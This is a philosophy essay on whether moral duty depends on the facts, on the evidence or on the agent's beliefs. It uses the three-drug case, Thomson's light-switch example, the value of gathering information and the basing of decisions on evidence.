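Now suppose the seriousness of wrongs is measured differently, so that leaving John partly cured counts as a wrong of 10 and killing him as a wrong of 15. Drug A is then certain to involve a wrong of 10, while drug B involves an average wrong of 7.5. The advice to Jill changes, and she is now told to gamble with drug B, which is terrible advice.

Graham might look for more plausible weights, perhaps ones that make killing much worse than letting someone die. But Zimmerman could adopt the same weights, because he uses "best" broadly enough to cover theories of rights and virtues as well as theories about consequences. Mason reaches a similar conclusion. If degrees of wrongness have quantities, they play the same role as degrees of badness. If they are only ranked, nobody can tell how much risk of a more serious wrong is worth taking to avoid a less serious one.

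The second half of the dilemma weakens Graham's position less than it may seem to. If he and Zimmerman give the same advice and differ only in what they call "wrong", then Zimmerman has not refuted objectivism either, only a version of it on which conscientious people avoid every known wrong, whatever the consequences.

Chappell objects on different grounds in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, arguing that a conscientious person doesn't ultimately care about avoiding wrongdoing at all. Suppose that tomorrow you will be able to help people a lot, help them a little or do nothing, and you know yourself well enough to expect that you will wrongly help only a little. You then learn that, through no fault of yours, both ways of helping may become impossible, in which case you would permissibly do nothing. Someone whose aim was to avoid wrongdoing should welcome this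 news, but a conscientious person would be sorry to hear it. If Chappell is right, this is a problem for both Zimmerman and Graham, because they identify the "ought" in dispute by what the conscientious person is chiefly concerned about, and she may instead be chiefly concerned about how good her options are.

Littlejohn suggests another reply for objectivists, which keeps the second premise. An adviser believes that a student ought to go to law school but knows that she won't apply. The adviser can conscientiously tell her that she ought to choose a highly ranked philosophy programme, meaning that she ought to do so *given* that she won't do what is best. Perhaps Jill likewise ought to give drug A given that she doesn't know which of the other drugs is the cure. Littlejohn admits that objectivists would still need to explain conditional duties. The cases also differ, because the student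 is unwilling to do what is best and Jill is not. And since people who don't know the facts always meet the condition, they would always act on the conditional duty.

### What the neighbour's burn shows

Objectivists have good examples too, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's Day's End (1990). A man comes home at nine every evening and flips the light switch in his hallway. One evening, through coincidences nobody could have predicted, flipping it causes a small flash of lightning in the house next door that badly burns his neighbour. The man is not at fault, but Thomson holds that he ought not to have flipped the switch and that he infringed his neighbour's claim not to be harmed.

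Thomson asks us to imagine bystanders who know what the switch will do. It would be weird for them to say to the man that he ought not to flip it if they tell him what will happen, but that he may if they don't. If the man had known about the lightning, flipping the switch would clearly have infringed a claim of the neighbour's. Thomson asks how the neighbour could have a claim that the man not burn him *culpably* without having a claim that the man not burn him. Objectivists make a related argument from what well-informed advisers say, which perspectivists such as Kiesewetter have tried to accommodate.

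Her other argument starts from Bernard Williams's observation that the man will feel terrible. He will lie awake, and years later he will shudder at the memory. We would think less of him if he merely remarked that it was sad that someone had been burned. Thomson thinks he shudders because he recognises that he did something he ought not to have done.

Thomson argues that he does not shudder simply because he caused the injury. She describes a householder who goes to bed early on a cold night and finds in the morning that a baby left on the doorstep has died. The householder did not cause the death, and Thomson holds that he infringed no claim, because nobody has a claim to be saved. Yet he will shudder too. A stranger across the river, who could also have saved the baby, will only think how sad it is. She thinks the householder ought to have taken the baby in, but the stranger had no such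 duty.

This is a serious attempt to explain something that prospectivists tend to pass over, but the three-drug case raises a problem for it. Suppose Jill gives drug A and later learns that B would have cured John. According to objectivism she did what she ought not to have done, just as the man at the switch did, yet she would hardly shudder. An objectivist can say that her wrong was slight, so suppose instead that the partial cure leaves John in pain for life, which was still better than an even chance of death. Jill might grieve for him, but she probably wouldn't think she ought to have given him drug B. If so, this kind of regret doesn't always accompany a breach of fact-relative duty.

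In another of Thomson's examples, a father carefully considers how to treat his feverish baby, concludes that he ought to starve it, and does so. The baby dies. A doctor may tell him that it wasn't his fault but that he really ought not to have starved it. Thomson sees no sense of "ought" in which the father's conclusion was true. The example is strong against belief-relative duty but much weaker against evidence-relative duty, because the medical evidence was against starving the baby, even if the father had an excuse for not knowing it.

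Thomson is also less of an objectivist than Moore was. She imagines a case in which kicking one person will very probably save another's life. You kick, but the other person dies anyway. In Moore's terms, the kick did only harm. Thomson thinks we naturally say that the kick was permissible, though she knows of no good argument on either side. She allows that probabilities may directly affect what people are permitted to do.

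Once probabilities count, it matters what they are relative to. Relative to all the facts, the rescue may have been certain to fail from the start. Relative to what anyone could have known, there was almost no chance that the light switch would burn the neighbour. Thomson distinguishes probabilities from people's estimates of them, so she can keep both verdicts if the rescue depended on real chance in the world and not only on missing information. But the risks that doctors face often involve no such chance, as with Jill's drug C, which was always going to kill John.

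### Must duty be able to guide us?

Many philosophers object, more simply, that objectivism is useless to Jill. Jackson thinks a theory of ethics has to include "a story from the inside of an agent", because only what is present to the agent's mind can guide action. Jill cannot follow the instruction to give John the best drug. If morality must be able to guide people who don't know all the facts, it cannot consist of instructions like that.

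Thomson answers that, given the odds, it would have been terrible to tell someone not to give the life-saving kick, but the kick could still have been wrong.

Graham answers by asking who must be able to use a moral theory for it to be true. Small children who lack the concepts of right and wrong cannot use any theory, and neither can adults who make a logical mistake every time they apply a principle. So the requirement has to be that somewhat idealised people can use the theory, and its defenders rarely say how idealised or why.

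Graham also argues that objective theories are useful under uncertainty. Suppose that pressing a button has a 50% chance of doing some good and a 50% chance of doing nothing. Someone who accepts objective utilitarianism, on which one ought to do whatever produces the most good, can work out that she should press it. In harder cases she can combine the theory's values with a theory of rational choice. A selfish person who thinks that only pleasure makes life go well does much the same when weighing the likely pleasures and pains of each option. Graham considers the complaint that she is then not guided by the moral theory alone, and replies that nobody ever is, since people always need logic to apply a theory.

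This shows that objectivists can give Jill sensible advice. But when Jill follows it, she uses only the values of a cure, a partial cure and a death. The objectivist's verdict that drug A is wrong plays no part in her reasoning. A prospectivist can fairly ask why the calculation that guides her should not determine her duty.

Mason is a prospectivist, but she does not think that the demand for guidance supports her view. Evidence-relative duty meets the demand if it is enough that a reasonably sensible person could follow the instruction, though a poor reasoner still could not. It fails if every person must be able to follow the instruction, whatever their limitations, because many people cannot work out what their evidence supports.

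Even belief-relative duty offers little guidance. Mason imagines someone who asks what to do because she is unsure whether keeping a promise matters more than producing good consequences. On Ross's later view, she should do whatever she thinks right, which doesn't help her because she doesn't know what to think.

### Harry's choice

Smith turned Mason's kind of doubt into a counterexample. Harry, a physician, has a patient, Renee, with a moderately serious tremor. He can leave it untreated or try one of two treatments, and the tremor might go away under any of the three options. In the worst case for each option, the tremor continues and Renee loses the use of a foot or hand. Smith values this outcome at −30 if Harry does nothing and she loses the use of her right foot, −110 if he tries the first treatment and she loses the use of her left hand, and −160 if he tries the second and she loses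 the use of her right hand.

Harry cannot estimate any of the probabilities. A reliable senior colleague then tells him only that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. He now knows that one of the treatments has a higher expected value, but not which one, and Renee could lose a hand if he guesses wrong. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would do nothing. Yet Harry knows that, according to prospectivism, doing nothing is wrong. So if Zimmerman's argument refutes objectivism, a parallel argument refutes prospectivism.

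The parallel argument would favour a rule of making the worst possible outcome as mild as possible. But the argument would also refute that rule, because one could describe an agent who knew too little to apply it. Smith concludes that an argument of this form cannot establish any account of duty, including the cautious rule.

In a note, Smith gives figures that would make the colleague's remark true. Without treatment, Renee has a 90% chance of losing the use of her foot, and with the first treatment she has only a 1% chance of losing the use of her hand. The expected value is −24 for doing nothing and 7 for the first treatment. With a difference this large, one may wonder whether Harry is right to do nothing and ignore such a reliable warning.

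Mason's version is cleaner. A physician has three options. If she takes the cautious one, the patient will probably lose a foot. Of the other two, one cures the patient and the other is fatal. A better reasoner could tell from her evidence which is which, but she cannot, and she knows both of these things. So the cautious option is certainly not the best bet on her evidence, yet she plainly should not guess between the other two.

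Littlejohn makes the same point with a case that requires a probability calculation. A patient will feel very ill for a few days without treatment. A safe drug would make her much better, an outcome worth 40. A statistics professor offers you two more drugs, a quick cure worth 80 and a slow poison worth −200. He will truthfully tell you which is the cure if you can give him the probability that a defective widget came from Betaville. If you answer wrongly, he will toss a mental coin to decide whether to tell the truth. Betaville makes 60% of the widgets, and 6% of those are defective. Alphatown makes the other 40%, and 3% of those are defective.

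You answer 75%, and he names a drug. Your answer is correct, because 36 of every 48 defective widgets come from Betaville. So your evidence establishes which drug is the cure, and giving that drug is the best option. But if you are bad at such sums, you shouldn't risk someone's life on your answer. Given these values, the safe drug is the better choice unless you are more than about 71% sure of your arithmetic.

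Zimmerman at first answered that people ought to do what is prospectively best even if they don't know what it is. Smith points out that prospectivism became attractive because it could help Jill when she didn't know what was in fact best. Feldman could have given Jill the same unhelpful answer, that she ought to choose the best drug even if she didn't know which it was.

Zimmerman has since narrowed his view. *Some Critical Comments on Zimmerman's Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (Bykvist, 2018) reports that in its latest form, duty depends only on the evidence the agent has actually availed herself of. Evidence that a physician has but cannot work through then no longer counts against her caution. But if she later thinks harder about the test results on her desk, she acquires a new duty rather than discovering what her duty was all along. Bykvist finds the implications of this version very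 troubling.

Bykvist would give up the premise about the conscientious person instead. Suppose someone is torn between two moral theories. On the first, one act is required and another is an atrocity, and on the second, the reverse is true. On both theories, a third act is slightly wrong. A conscientious person could sensibly choose the third act, knowing that it is wrong whichever theory is true. Bykvist argues that such a choice can be rational when the uncertainty is about morality itself. If he is right, the premise is false and Zimmerman's argument against objectivism fails, though prospectivism may still be true.

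### Mason's own case

Mason accepts that examples of this kind are as much a problem for prospectivism as for objectivism. She thinks they show that we also need a more subjective "ought" for people who cannot work out what the evidence supports. Her own argument starts from what makes drug A worth giving, which is that John would be far better off partly cured than dead. It does not rely on Jill's conscience or on guidance.

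Her comparison with tennis applies to Jill. If only a complete cure had any value, drug A's partial cure would be worth 0, the same as death, while drugs B and C would each be worth 50. In that case, Jill should gamble like the tennis player. But John's welfare is what matters, so she should not gamble.

An absolute rule may leave people without guidance when they don't know how to obey it, but Mason doesn't count this against the rule. A sponge cake recipe may include a substitute for white sugar, such as brown sugar, but no substitute for eggs. Similarly, suppose someone has to press one of three buttons. The first will certainly kill one person. Of the other two, one will kill a thousand people and the other will kill nobody. An absolute rule against killing requires pressing the harmless button, and it provides no second-best option for someone who doesn't know which button that is.

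An objectivist can grant that risk affects what it is *rational* to do and still ask why it should affect what is *right*. Mason answers that rightness is an instruction to an agent, which should fit the agent's position as far as its aim allows, and that we already have the word "best" for the option that would in fact do most good. This comes close to bringing back the demand for guidance, but she requires only that the instruction take account of uncertainty where the underlying values allow, not that everyone be able to follow it. This more modest requirement is more plausible, and it supports prospectivism for most of the decisions that doctors and drivers make, where one outcome can be better or worse than another by some amount.

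### If "ought" has several senses

Perhaps Feldman and Zimmerman are both right. Jill ought to give drug B in the fact-relative sense, which Parfit also recognised, and drug A in the evidence-relative sense. Mason grants that we talk in both ways. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she may say that prescribing B would have been right, because she wants to learn from the case. John may say that she was right to prescribe A, because he wants doctors who don't take reckless chances.

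Zimmerman objects that distinguishing senses of "ought" leaves Jill without an answer. He imagines that one drug is in fact best for John, that Jill believes a second is best and that her evidence favours a third. She asks what she ought to do, and you tell her that it depends on the sense of "ought". She can fairly reply that she wants to know which of these "oughts" she ought to act on, since she can give John only one drug. Zimmerman also doubts that the word has a separate sense for every theory philosophers might invent.

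His complaint has less force in the three-drug case. If nobody knows which of B and C is the cure, Jill cannot use the advice "give the one that cures", and only the evidence-relative answer helps her. Someone who accepts several senses of "should" can say this without denying that the other senses exist. Chappell goes further and suggests that Jill's question has no fixed answer, because it means something like "What should I do relative to the relevant evidence?" and people who assess her choice from different positions will count different evidence as relevant.

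Even if we accept several senses, we can still disagree about what people owe one another. According to Littlejohn, Zimmerman holds that we have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on us, but no right not to be harmed. On this view the man at the light switch violated no right of his neighbour's, and he apparently owes no compensation. Thomson holds that we do have a claim against being harmed, so on her view the man infringed his neighbour's claim. She is less sure about risks. If someone plays Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, and the gun doesn't fire, she denies that he has been harmed. She also finds it hard to say how large a risk must be before it infringes a claim.

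Suppose a colleague of Jill's, knowing no more than she does, gives John drug B and cures him. Everyone can agree that this was right in the fact-relative sense and wrong in the evidence-relative sense, but still disagree about whether John has a complaint. He is completely cured, but his doctor took an even chance of killing him when a safe drug would have relieved most of the problem.

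## Which evidence counts, and when one must look for more

In the three-drug case, the evidence is easy to identify because Jill has read the literature, has forgotten nothing and has nobody to ask. Most doctors could recall or find more information than they have in mind, so for them "what the evidence supports" can mean several things.

Suppose Ruth, a hospital doctor, is treating a man with a chest infection. She is thinking only of his symptoms, which call for amoxicillin, a form of penicillin. She read in his notes this morning that he is allergic to penicillin, but it has slipped her mind. If she asked him what else he takes, he would name a cholesterol drug that is dangerous to combine with clarithromycin, the obvious substitute. The hospital's laboratory has also found that his infection resists doxycycline, the next choice, but a clerk misspelt his name, so Ruth would not find the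 result even if she looked.

| Body of evidence | What it adds | Drug it supports |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth has in mind | His symptoms | Amoxicillin |
| What she possesses but has overlooked | The allergy | Clarithromycin |
| What she could easily get | The cholesterol drug | Doxycycline |
| What the hospital holds | The resistance | Levofloxacin |

Each row keeps the information in the rows above it.

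In 2008 Zimmerman held the view in the second row, on which Jill ought to follow her evidence even if she is not making full use of it. His later view, on which only a person's actual, justified beliefs count, seems to favour the top row. He adopted it in *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*, and a review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists some awkward results. If you borrow a book, promise to return it and then forget about it, the owner surely still has a right to get it back. On Zimmerman's later view, that right depends on whether your remaining beliefs make returning the book your best option, and they may not. In another example, the defence has refuted the case against an innocent defendant, but the jury misjudges the evidence through unconscious racial bias and convicts. Anyone who goes by the jury's total evidence can say at once that it had a duty to acquit, whereas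 Zimmerman has to set aside the jurors' irrational beliefs and ask what the rest supported.

Going by all the evidence a person possesses gives better answers here, but a worse one for Mason's physician, who has evidence that shows which of two drugs is deadly and cannot work it out. Ruth, by contrast, only has to reread a page. It may be reasonable to hold people to evidence they could recall with a moment's thought, and not to evidence they could use only by doing a calculation beyond them, though there is no sharp line between the two.

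What Ruth could easily find out matters in a different way. She could easily learn about the man's cholesterol drug, so she has a reason to ask him, but she has a reason to avoid clarithromycin only once he has answered. If she gave doxycycline without asking him, she would be passing over clarithromycin for no reason and would choose a better drug by luck. Ruth could not have found the laboratory result, but the hospital had it and let her prescribe without it, so the patient has a complaint against the hospital that he may not have against her.

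### The problem of advice

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can also assess a decision by the assessor's evidence. The assessor may know more than the person deciding. Suppose Jill asks her colleague Jack what she ought to do, and Jack knows that drug B is the cure. He says, "You ought to give B." This seems true and seems to answer her question, but on the evidence she has when she asks, she ought to give drug A. If Jack is right, her duty apparently depends on facts she doesn't know. *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* (Fox 2019) counts such advice among the main motives for objectivism.

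Zimmerman first replied that Jack may be justified in saying this even though it isn't true when he says it. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, finds that unsatisfying, because Jack's answer doesn't look like a justified lie. Saying that Jack means "ought" relative to his own evidence doesn't help, because Jill was asking about "ought" relative to hers, and he wouldn't be answering her question.

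It is also not enough that Jack's answer becomes true by changing Jill's evidence. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a guru who knows that one option would be disastrous and perversely recommends it. If the person asking has good reason to trust the guru, her evidence now favours the disastrous option, so the bad advice also becomes true.

In 2014 Zimmerman argued that Jill is asking what she ought to do later, not immediately, because she has time to wait for an answer. He takes her question to mean, roughly, "What would I have a duty to do later if, between now and then, we both did what we ought to do?" Jack ought to share what he knows. If he does, Jill will have evidence that B is the cure, and her duty will then be to give it. So "You ought to give B" is a true answer to her question.

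Kiesewetter replies with a case he calls Jackass. Jill asks Jack as before, but he shrugs and won't tell her. She knows that he knows which drug is the cure, so she knows that if they both did what they ought, her duty would be to give B or C, not A. Drug A is therefore wrong in the sense of "ought" that Zimmerman finds in her question. But a conscientious Jill would still give A. Zimmerman's argument against objectivism had the same pattern, so it now counts against his own account of advice. He could say that "ought" means one thing when Jill asks Jack and another when she deliberates alone. But if she then concludes that she ought to give A after all, she seems to be using the word in the same sense as before.

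Kiesewetter thinks Zimmerman uses the wrong body of evidence. Zimmerman ties all of Jill's present duties to her present evidence, including her duties about what to do later. Kiesewetter accepts this only for what she must do at once. Someone who promises on Monday to help a friend on Friday already has that duty on Monday, so she ought not to leave on Tuesday for a trip that would keep her away. If she goes, she will be unable to help on Friday, and since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, she will then have no duty to help. So leaving on Tuesday must be wrong because of the duty she already has on Tuesday to help on Friday.

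For duties like this, Kiesewetter proposes a different constraint. A fact is a reason now for someone to do something later only if it would be part of her evidence at that later time, provided she did everything she had decisive reason to do until then. Say that Jill asks at noon and must treat John at five. If Jack is willing to tell her, and she does what she has most reason to do, which includes listening to him, she will know by five that B is the cure. That fact therefore counts at noon, when it is already true that she ought to give B at five. If Jack refuses and she has no other way of finding out, she ought to give A. "Ought" has the same meaning in Jill's question, Jack's answer and Jill's deliberation.

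On this view Jack has some control over whether his advice is true. Suppose he intends to stop Jill from giving B, perhaps by locking it away, and tells her she ought to give A. Kiesewetter accepts that Jack's advice is correct but thinks it is still bad advice, because advisers should also help people pursue what they care about, and Jack could help Jill far more by changing his plans. That is plausible, though some readers will feel that Jack has said something false. Untrustworthy advisers like the guru raise further questions, which Kiesewetter takes up elsewhere.

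The argument from advice may also prove too much. Well-informed people seem able to tell others truly what they ought to *believe*, and Fox points out that, by the same reasoning, what people ought to believe would also depend on the facts. Anyone who thinks the crowd at the match was right to expect a defeat, given the score, will reject that conclusion, and so needs another explanation of advice anyway.

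### Reasons or values

As Kiesewetter says, Zimmerman could adopt this solution and keep the rest of his view. But Kiesewetter would also stop defining the view in terms of value. On his definition, people ought to do what their available reasons favour. A reason is a fact that counts for or against an act, and it is available if it is part of the person's evidence. The fact that B is the cure would be a strong reason to give it, but it isn't part of Jill's evidence. She does know that A would relieve John's complaint and that B and C each have an even chance of killing him, and these reasons favour A.

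The two definitions give the same verdict on Jill but different results for some moral theories. Zimmerman intends his framework to suit all moral theories, and he says that what "matters morally" for one sort of Kantian is whether everyone could act on the principle behind an act. Giving drug A passes this test, because everyone could act on a principle like "choose the treatment with the best prospects for my patient". Gambling on drug B fails it, because nobody could rationally want their own doctor to do that. So for this Kantian, drug A is *actually* best by the standard that matters morally. If the theory recommends the actually best act, it therefore counts as objectivist under Zimmerman's definitions, even though it recommends the safe drug because of what Jill doesn't know.

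Zimmerman's argument against objectivism has a similar problem. It depends on there being an option like drug A, which is certainly not the best but is much better than the worst. If an act either conforms to a suitable principle or fails to, there is no middle option. Zimmerman offers an example for Kantians who stress respect. A friend is short of money, and you can't tell whether respect calls for offering some or for staying out of it, so a compromise might be your best bet. Kiesewetter answers that although respect may come in degrees, conformity to a rule does not, and that what respect requires may itself depend on what you know. He adds that the problem of ignorance also arises for belief, and it is very doubtful that people ought to believe whatever has the most value.

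However, reasons are less exact than values. Given numerical values for cure and death, one can calculate how sure of drug B Jill would have to be before giving it. Calling the risk of death "a strong reason" doesn't provide such a threshold. Numerical values also help one decide how much effort to put into finding out more.

### What a test is worth

A driver ought to look behind the car before reversing. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, uses this example to introduce what Gideon Rosen calls "procedural epistemic obligations", requirements to take steps to inform yourself about matters that might affect whether your conduct is permissible. These obligations derive from other duties, in this case the duty not to harm people.

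It is hard to state a duty to inquire that doesn't depend on other duties. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020), a duty to question all one's beliefs seems to be poor advice, and a duty to reflect to some reasonable degree is too vague to help. Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, considers a derivative duty instead. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, sets out Smith's version for fact-relative theories. On this version, a person has a duty to acquire information just when acquiring it would lead her to do as well as possible by her later duties, weighted by importance. Other duties may outweigh this one. Similarly, if I have promised to collect you from the airport at 9.30, and will manage it only if I leave home before 8.45, I have a derivative duty to leave before then.

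The three-drug case shows how to work out what information is worth. Suppose that a perfect test would tell Jill which of drugs B and C is the cure. Without the test, her best option is drug A, worth 80. If she runs the test, there is an even chance that it will point to B and an even chance that it will point to C. Either way she will give John the cure, worth 100, so the expected value of testing is:

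½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100

The test is therefore worth running if its drawbacks amount to less than 20. If they amount to 5, perhaps because John must give a blood sample and wait a day, testing has an expected value of 95. If they amount to 30, she should give him drug A without testing. A test that couldn't change her choice, such as one that showed how long he had had the rash, would be worth nothing. A test that was sometimes wrong would be worth less than 20.

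Suppose you can learn which one of several exclusive possibilities is true without giving up anything you value, and that you will then revise your beliefs properly and choose the option with the highest expected value. Learning before you choose never lowers the expected value of your decision, and it raises that value if there is any chance that what you learn will make another option look better than your original choice. Philosophers usually credit this general result to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that Janina Hosiasson proved it in 1931.

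This holds only on average, and true information can lead to a worse result. In Pettigrew's example, you think sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected value of 7, so you would stay in. If you then learn that it isn't raining, the expected value of going out rises to 10, so you go, find that it is windy and get 6 instead of 8. It still made sense to find out. You had a two-thirds chance of learning that it was dry and going out, for an expected 10, and a one-third chance of learning that it was raining and staying in, for 8. That averages about 9.3, which is more than the 8 you would get by staying in without finding out.

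Suppose Jill skips the test, which would reduce the value of the outcome by 5, and gives John drug A, which works as expected. Her choice of drug was right on the evidence she had. But her earlier choice not to test was wrong, because she gave up an option worth 95 for one worth 80. John may well thank her, but he still has part of a skin complaint that she could have cured completely if she had tested first. Someone who reviews only the prescription will not notice the mistake.

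### Does the duty to inquire follow the facts?

An objectivist cannot easily say that Jill should have tested. Drug B was the cure, so the best thing she could have done was to give it at once, which would have been worth 100, compared with 95 if she tested first. On this view, people have no fact-relative duty to sacrifice anything for information if they could do the best thing without it. Smith's principle avoids this result because it depends on what the person would actually go on to do. Jill would give A without the test and B with it, so testing would lead to 95 instead of 80.

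That works for Jill's case but not for the driver's. If there is nobody behind the car, looking makes no difference, so on the fact-relative principle the driver has no duty to look. She could find out whether she had the duty only by looking. It is more natural to say that she must look because, for all she knows, there may be a child behind the car. The duty to inquire is then evidence-relative. It depends on what she already has reason to think about the chances of learning something important, so she doesn't need a further inquiry to know whether she has it.

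Objectivists can accept much of this. As Kiesewetter says, they can agree that a journalist may have to double-check a true story, though she wouldn't have to if she knew for certain that it was true. They will add that she has this duty even if she is unaware of the considerations that make checking necessary.

Smith's paper criticizes belief-relative theories, which face a more serious problem. In her main example, a manager, Claire, must lay off one of two employees. The most just option is to lay off the one she believes to be less productive. If she has no belief about that, the next best option is to lay off Max, who joined more recently. She could easily find out who is less productive, and surely she ought to. But on a belief-relative theory, she will do her duty whether or not she investigates. If she does, she will have a duty to lay off the less productive employee, and if she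 doesn't, she will have a duty to lay off Max.

Smith argues that Claire has no reason to investigate merely because the duty she would then have is weightier. Suppose one friend asks Devon to look after a cat, another asks him to look after a goldfish, and both could easily find someone else. Breaking a promise about the cat would be worse, but that is no reason for Devon to promise to look after the cat rather than the fish. Smith concludes that people do badly if they violate a duty they have created but earn no credit for fulfilling it. If so, Claire's two options rank equally, and the theory does not imply that she should investigate.

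Swenson thinks that the two examples differ. An employer who can't pay a living wage, and pays as close to it as possible, does nothing wrong, but the result is regrettable. Claire's uninformed choice is also regrettable, but promising to look after the fish is not. A belief-relative theory can therefore rank Claire's options by how close they come to an ideal of justice. Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, objects that this doesn't help if Claire is unsure how accurate her investigation will be, and proposes a calculation like Jill's. Laying off the less productive employee counts as 0 and laying off the other as about −1. If each employee is about equally likely to be the less productive, an uninformed choice has an expected value of about −0.5. A choice made after an investigation that is 99% accurate has an expected value of about −0.01, so Claire should investigate.

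This calculation gives the right answer, but it counts laying off the wrong person as a loss even when Claire has done exactly what she believed she should. There is no such loss under a strict belief-relative theory, but there is under an evidence-relative theory, which weights how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability given the evidence. Smith's objection is therefore a good reason to prefer evidence-relative duty to belief-relative duty.

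Prospectivists still have to explain why inquiry seems to reveal duties instead of changing them, a point also raised against Zimmerman in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Kiesewetter's constraint partly explains this. If Jill ought to run the test, and the test would show that B is the cure, she already has a duty to give B later, and she discovers that duty by testing.

### Avoiding the evidence

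If duty depends on evidence, people might try to escape their duties by avoiding evidence. Suppose a doctor receives a letter from the maker of a drug she often prescribes and guesses that it is a recall notice. If she opened it, she might have to call forty patients, so she throws it away unopened. A month later she has forgotten the letter, and on the evidence she now has, the drug is the best choice for a new patient. She prescribes it, and it harms him. Did she act permissibly?

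One answer is that she did, but that she was wrong to throw the letter away. This fits the verdict on Jill, who was right to give drug A after wrongly skipping the test. But it seems to let the doctor gain too much by making herself ignorant. The patient's complaint is surely about the drug he was given, and this answer replaces it with a complaint about a letter the doctor threw away before she met him. A defender can reply that throwing the letter away was a grave wrong because of the harm it risked, so the doctor gains little by doing it.

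Others would judge her by the evidence she would have had if she had investigated properly. She would then have known about the recall, so it was wrong to prescribe the drug. This view seems right in her case but disastrous in Jill's. Jill would have known that B was the cure if she had run the test, so on this view she ought now to give John drug B, even though she still can't tell it from the poison.

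Whether the doctor is to blame for the harm is a separate question from whether the prescription was permissible. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a view on which people are directly blameworthy only for what they are aware of doing, but can be indirectly blameworthy for what they do in ignorance if they are to blame for that ignorance. Some philosophers reject indirect blame and blame the person only for the original failure to find out.

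Those who accept indirect blame have to say when ignorance is culpable. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two rival views. Volitionists blame people for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to find out more. This doctor may well have been aware of that, but a doctor so complacent that it never occurs to her to read recall notices would escape blame. Attributionists blame people whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. They can blame the complacent doctor, but apparently not one who cares deeply about her patients and forgets to open her post.

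Avoiding evidence seldom works as neatly as in this example, because people usually have a reason for avoiding it. *You Oughta Know* argues that, barring exceptional cases, it is immoral to choose to remain ignorant of facts that would be enough to make one do what morality requires. The people it discusses already suspect, rightly, that they are acting wrongly, and the grounds for that suspicion are themselves evidence. As long as the doctor remembers the unopened letter, she has reason to think that the drug may be dangerous, and prescribing it is wrong on the evidence she has. Even if she talked herself out of her worries, as Clifford's shipowner did, she would still have that evidence.

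An institution can keep evidence from the people who need it even when nobody forgets anything. Suppose a hospital sends all drug recall notices to an office that never contacts the doctors, and the doctors have every reason to think they would hear of any recall. A doctor who then prescribes a recalled drug may have done nothing wrong, but the hospital has, because it had the notice and set up a system in which she would never see it.

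## Having good evidence and deciding because of it

A decision-maker can have good evidence without deciding because of it. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for three months' rent. The file contains the lease and bank records that show no payments, and the tenant has offered no proof that he paid. The judge reads the file and orders him to pay, but because she dislikes people from his country. Another judge with an identical file can't be bothered to think about it, so he tosses a coin and also rules for the landlord.

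Both orders are correct, and unlike Clifford's shipowner, both judges had strong evidence for what they decided. But if the tenants had produced receipts for every month, the prejudiced judge would still have ruled against the tenant in her case, and her colleague would still have tossed the coin.

### Well-founded beliefs and well-grounded decisions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, what epistemologists call the basing relation holds between a reason and a belief just when the person holds the belief for that reason. In *Well-Founded Belief*, Bondy and Carter compare having good reasons for a belief but holding it on a bad basis to doing the right thing for the wrong reasons.

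Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, discuss a man called Alfred who has good evidence for two claims, "p" and "if p then q". He also believes q, but only because he likes the sound of the sentence. In their terms his belief is justified, because it fits his evidence, but it is not well-founded. Many other philosophers would simply call it unjustified, since they think a justified belief must rest on a good reason. On Feldman and Conee's definition, a belief is well-founded just when:

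1. it fits the evidence the person has at the time;
2. the person holds it on the basis of some body of that evidence, which it also fits; and
3. the person has no more inclusive body of evidence that it does not fit.

The third condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose the landlord's file also contains a rent receipt and an expert's report that the receipt is forged. The lease and bank records support the landlord, and so does the whole file. But the lease, bank records and receipt, without the expert's report, do not. A judge who relies only on the lease and bank records, without addressing the receipt, has a belief that fits her evidence but is not well-founded.

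The matching definition for decisions is that a decision is **well-grounded** just when:

1. the evidence the person has at the time adequately supports making it, given what is at stake; and
2. the person makes it because of some body of that evidence, which itself supports it adequately, and no more inclusive body of the person's evidence fails to support it.

Stakes matter to a decision because it has to suit what might happen if the belief behind it is false, whereas a belief only has to fit the evidence. The definition also treats inquiry differently. Feldman and Conee consider a headstrong young physicist, another of Hilary Kornblith's examples, who is too pleased with his own paper to hear a colleague's devastating objection. If he hears nothing, they say, he may be an unpleasant fellow, but his belief in his theory is as justified as before. That may be right about the belief. But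 if he were about to build a reactor based on the theory, one of his options would be to ask for objections first, and his evidence might well support doing that.

### What it takes to decide because of the evidence

On the simplest account of the basing relation, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes or sustains it. But evidence can cause a decision in the wrong way. The bank records might remind a judge of her own overdraft and put her in such a bad mood that she rules against the tenant out of spite. The records would then have caused her ruling, but she would not have based it on what they showed.

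The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several repairs, and Ru Ye's is easy to apply to the judge. On this account, the reason must cause the belief, and do so because the person believes that the reason supports the belief. The bad-tempered judge fails this test because her view of what the records proved had nothing to do with how they affected her.

Other philosophers think it is enough to believe that one's reason for a belief is good, whatever caused the belief. They appeal to an example of Keith Lehrer's. A lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, which indicate that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders. He then finds a complicated argument that proves it. The crimes are so horrible that the argument alone could not overcome his wish to blame one person for all of them, so only the cards keep him convinced. Yet he understands the proof, and Lehrer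 thinks it gives him knowledge. Alvin Goldman finds this unconvincing, because a man who believes something solely because of the cards does not have a justified belief.

Goldman's answer is the better one for public decisions. The prejudiced judge may sincerely think the file is an excellent reason for her order. If that were enough, she could make her decision well grounded merely by noticing that the evidence happened to support it.

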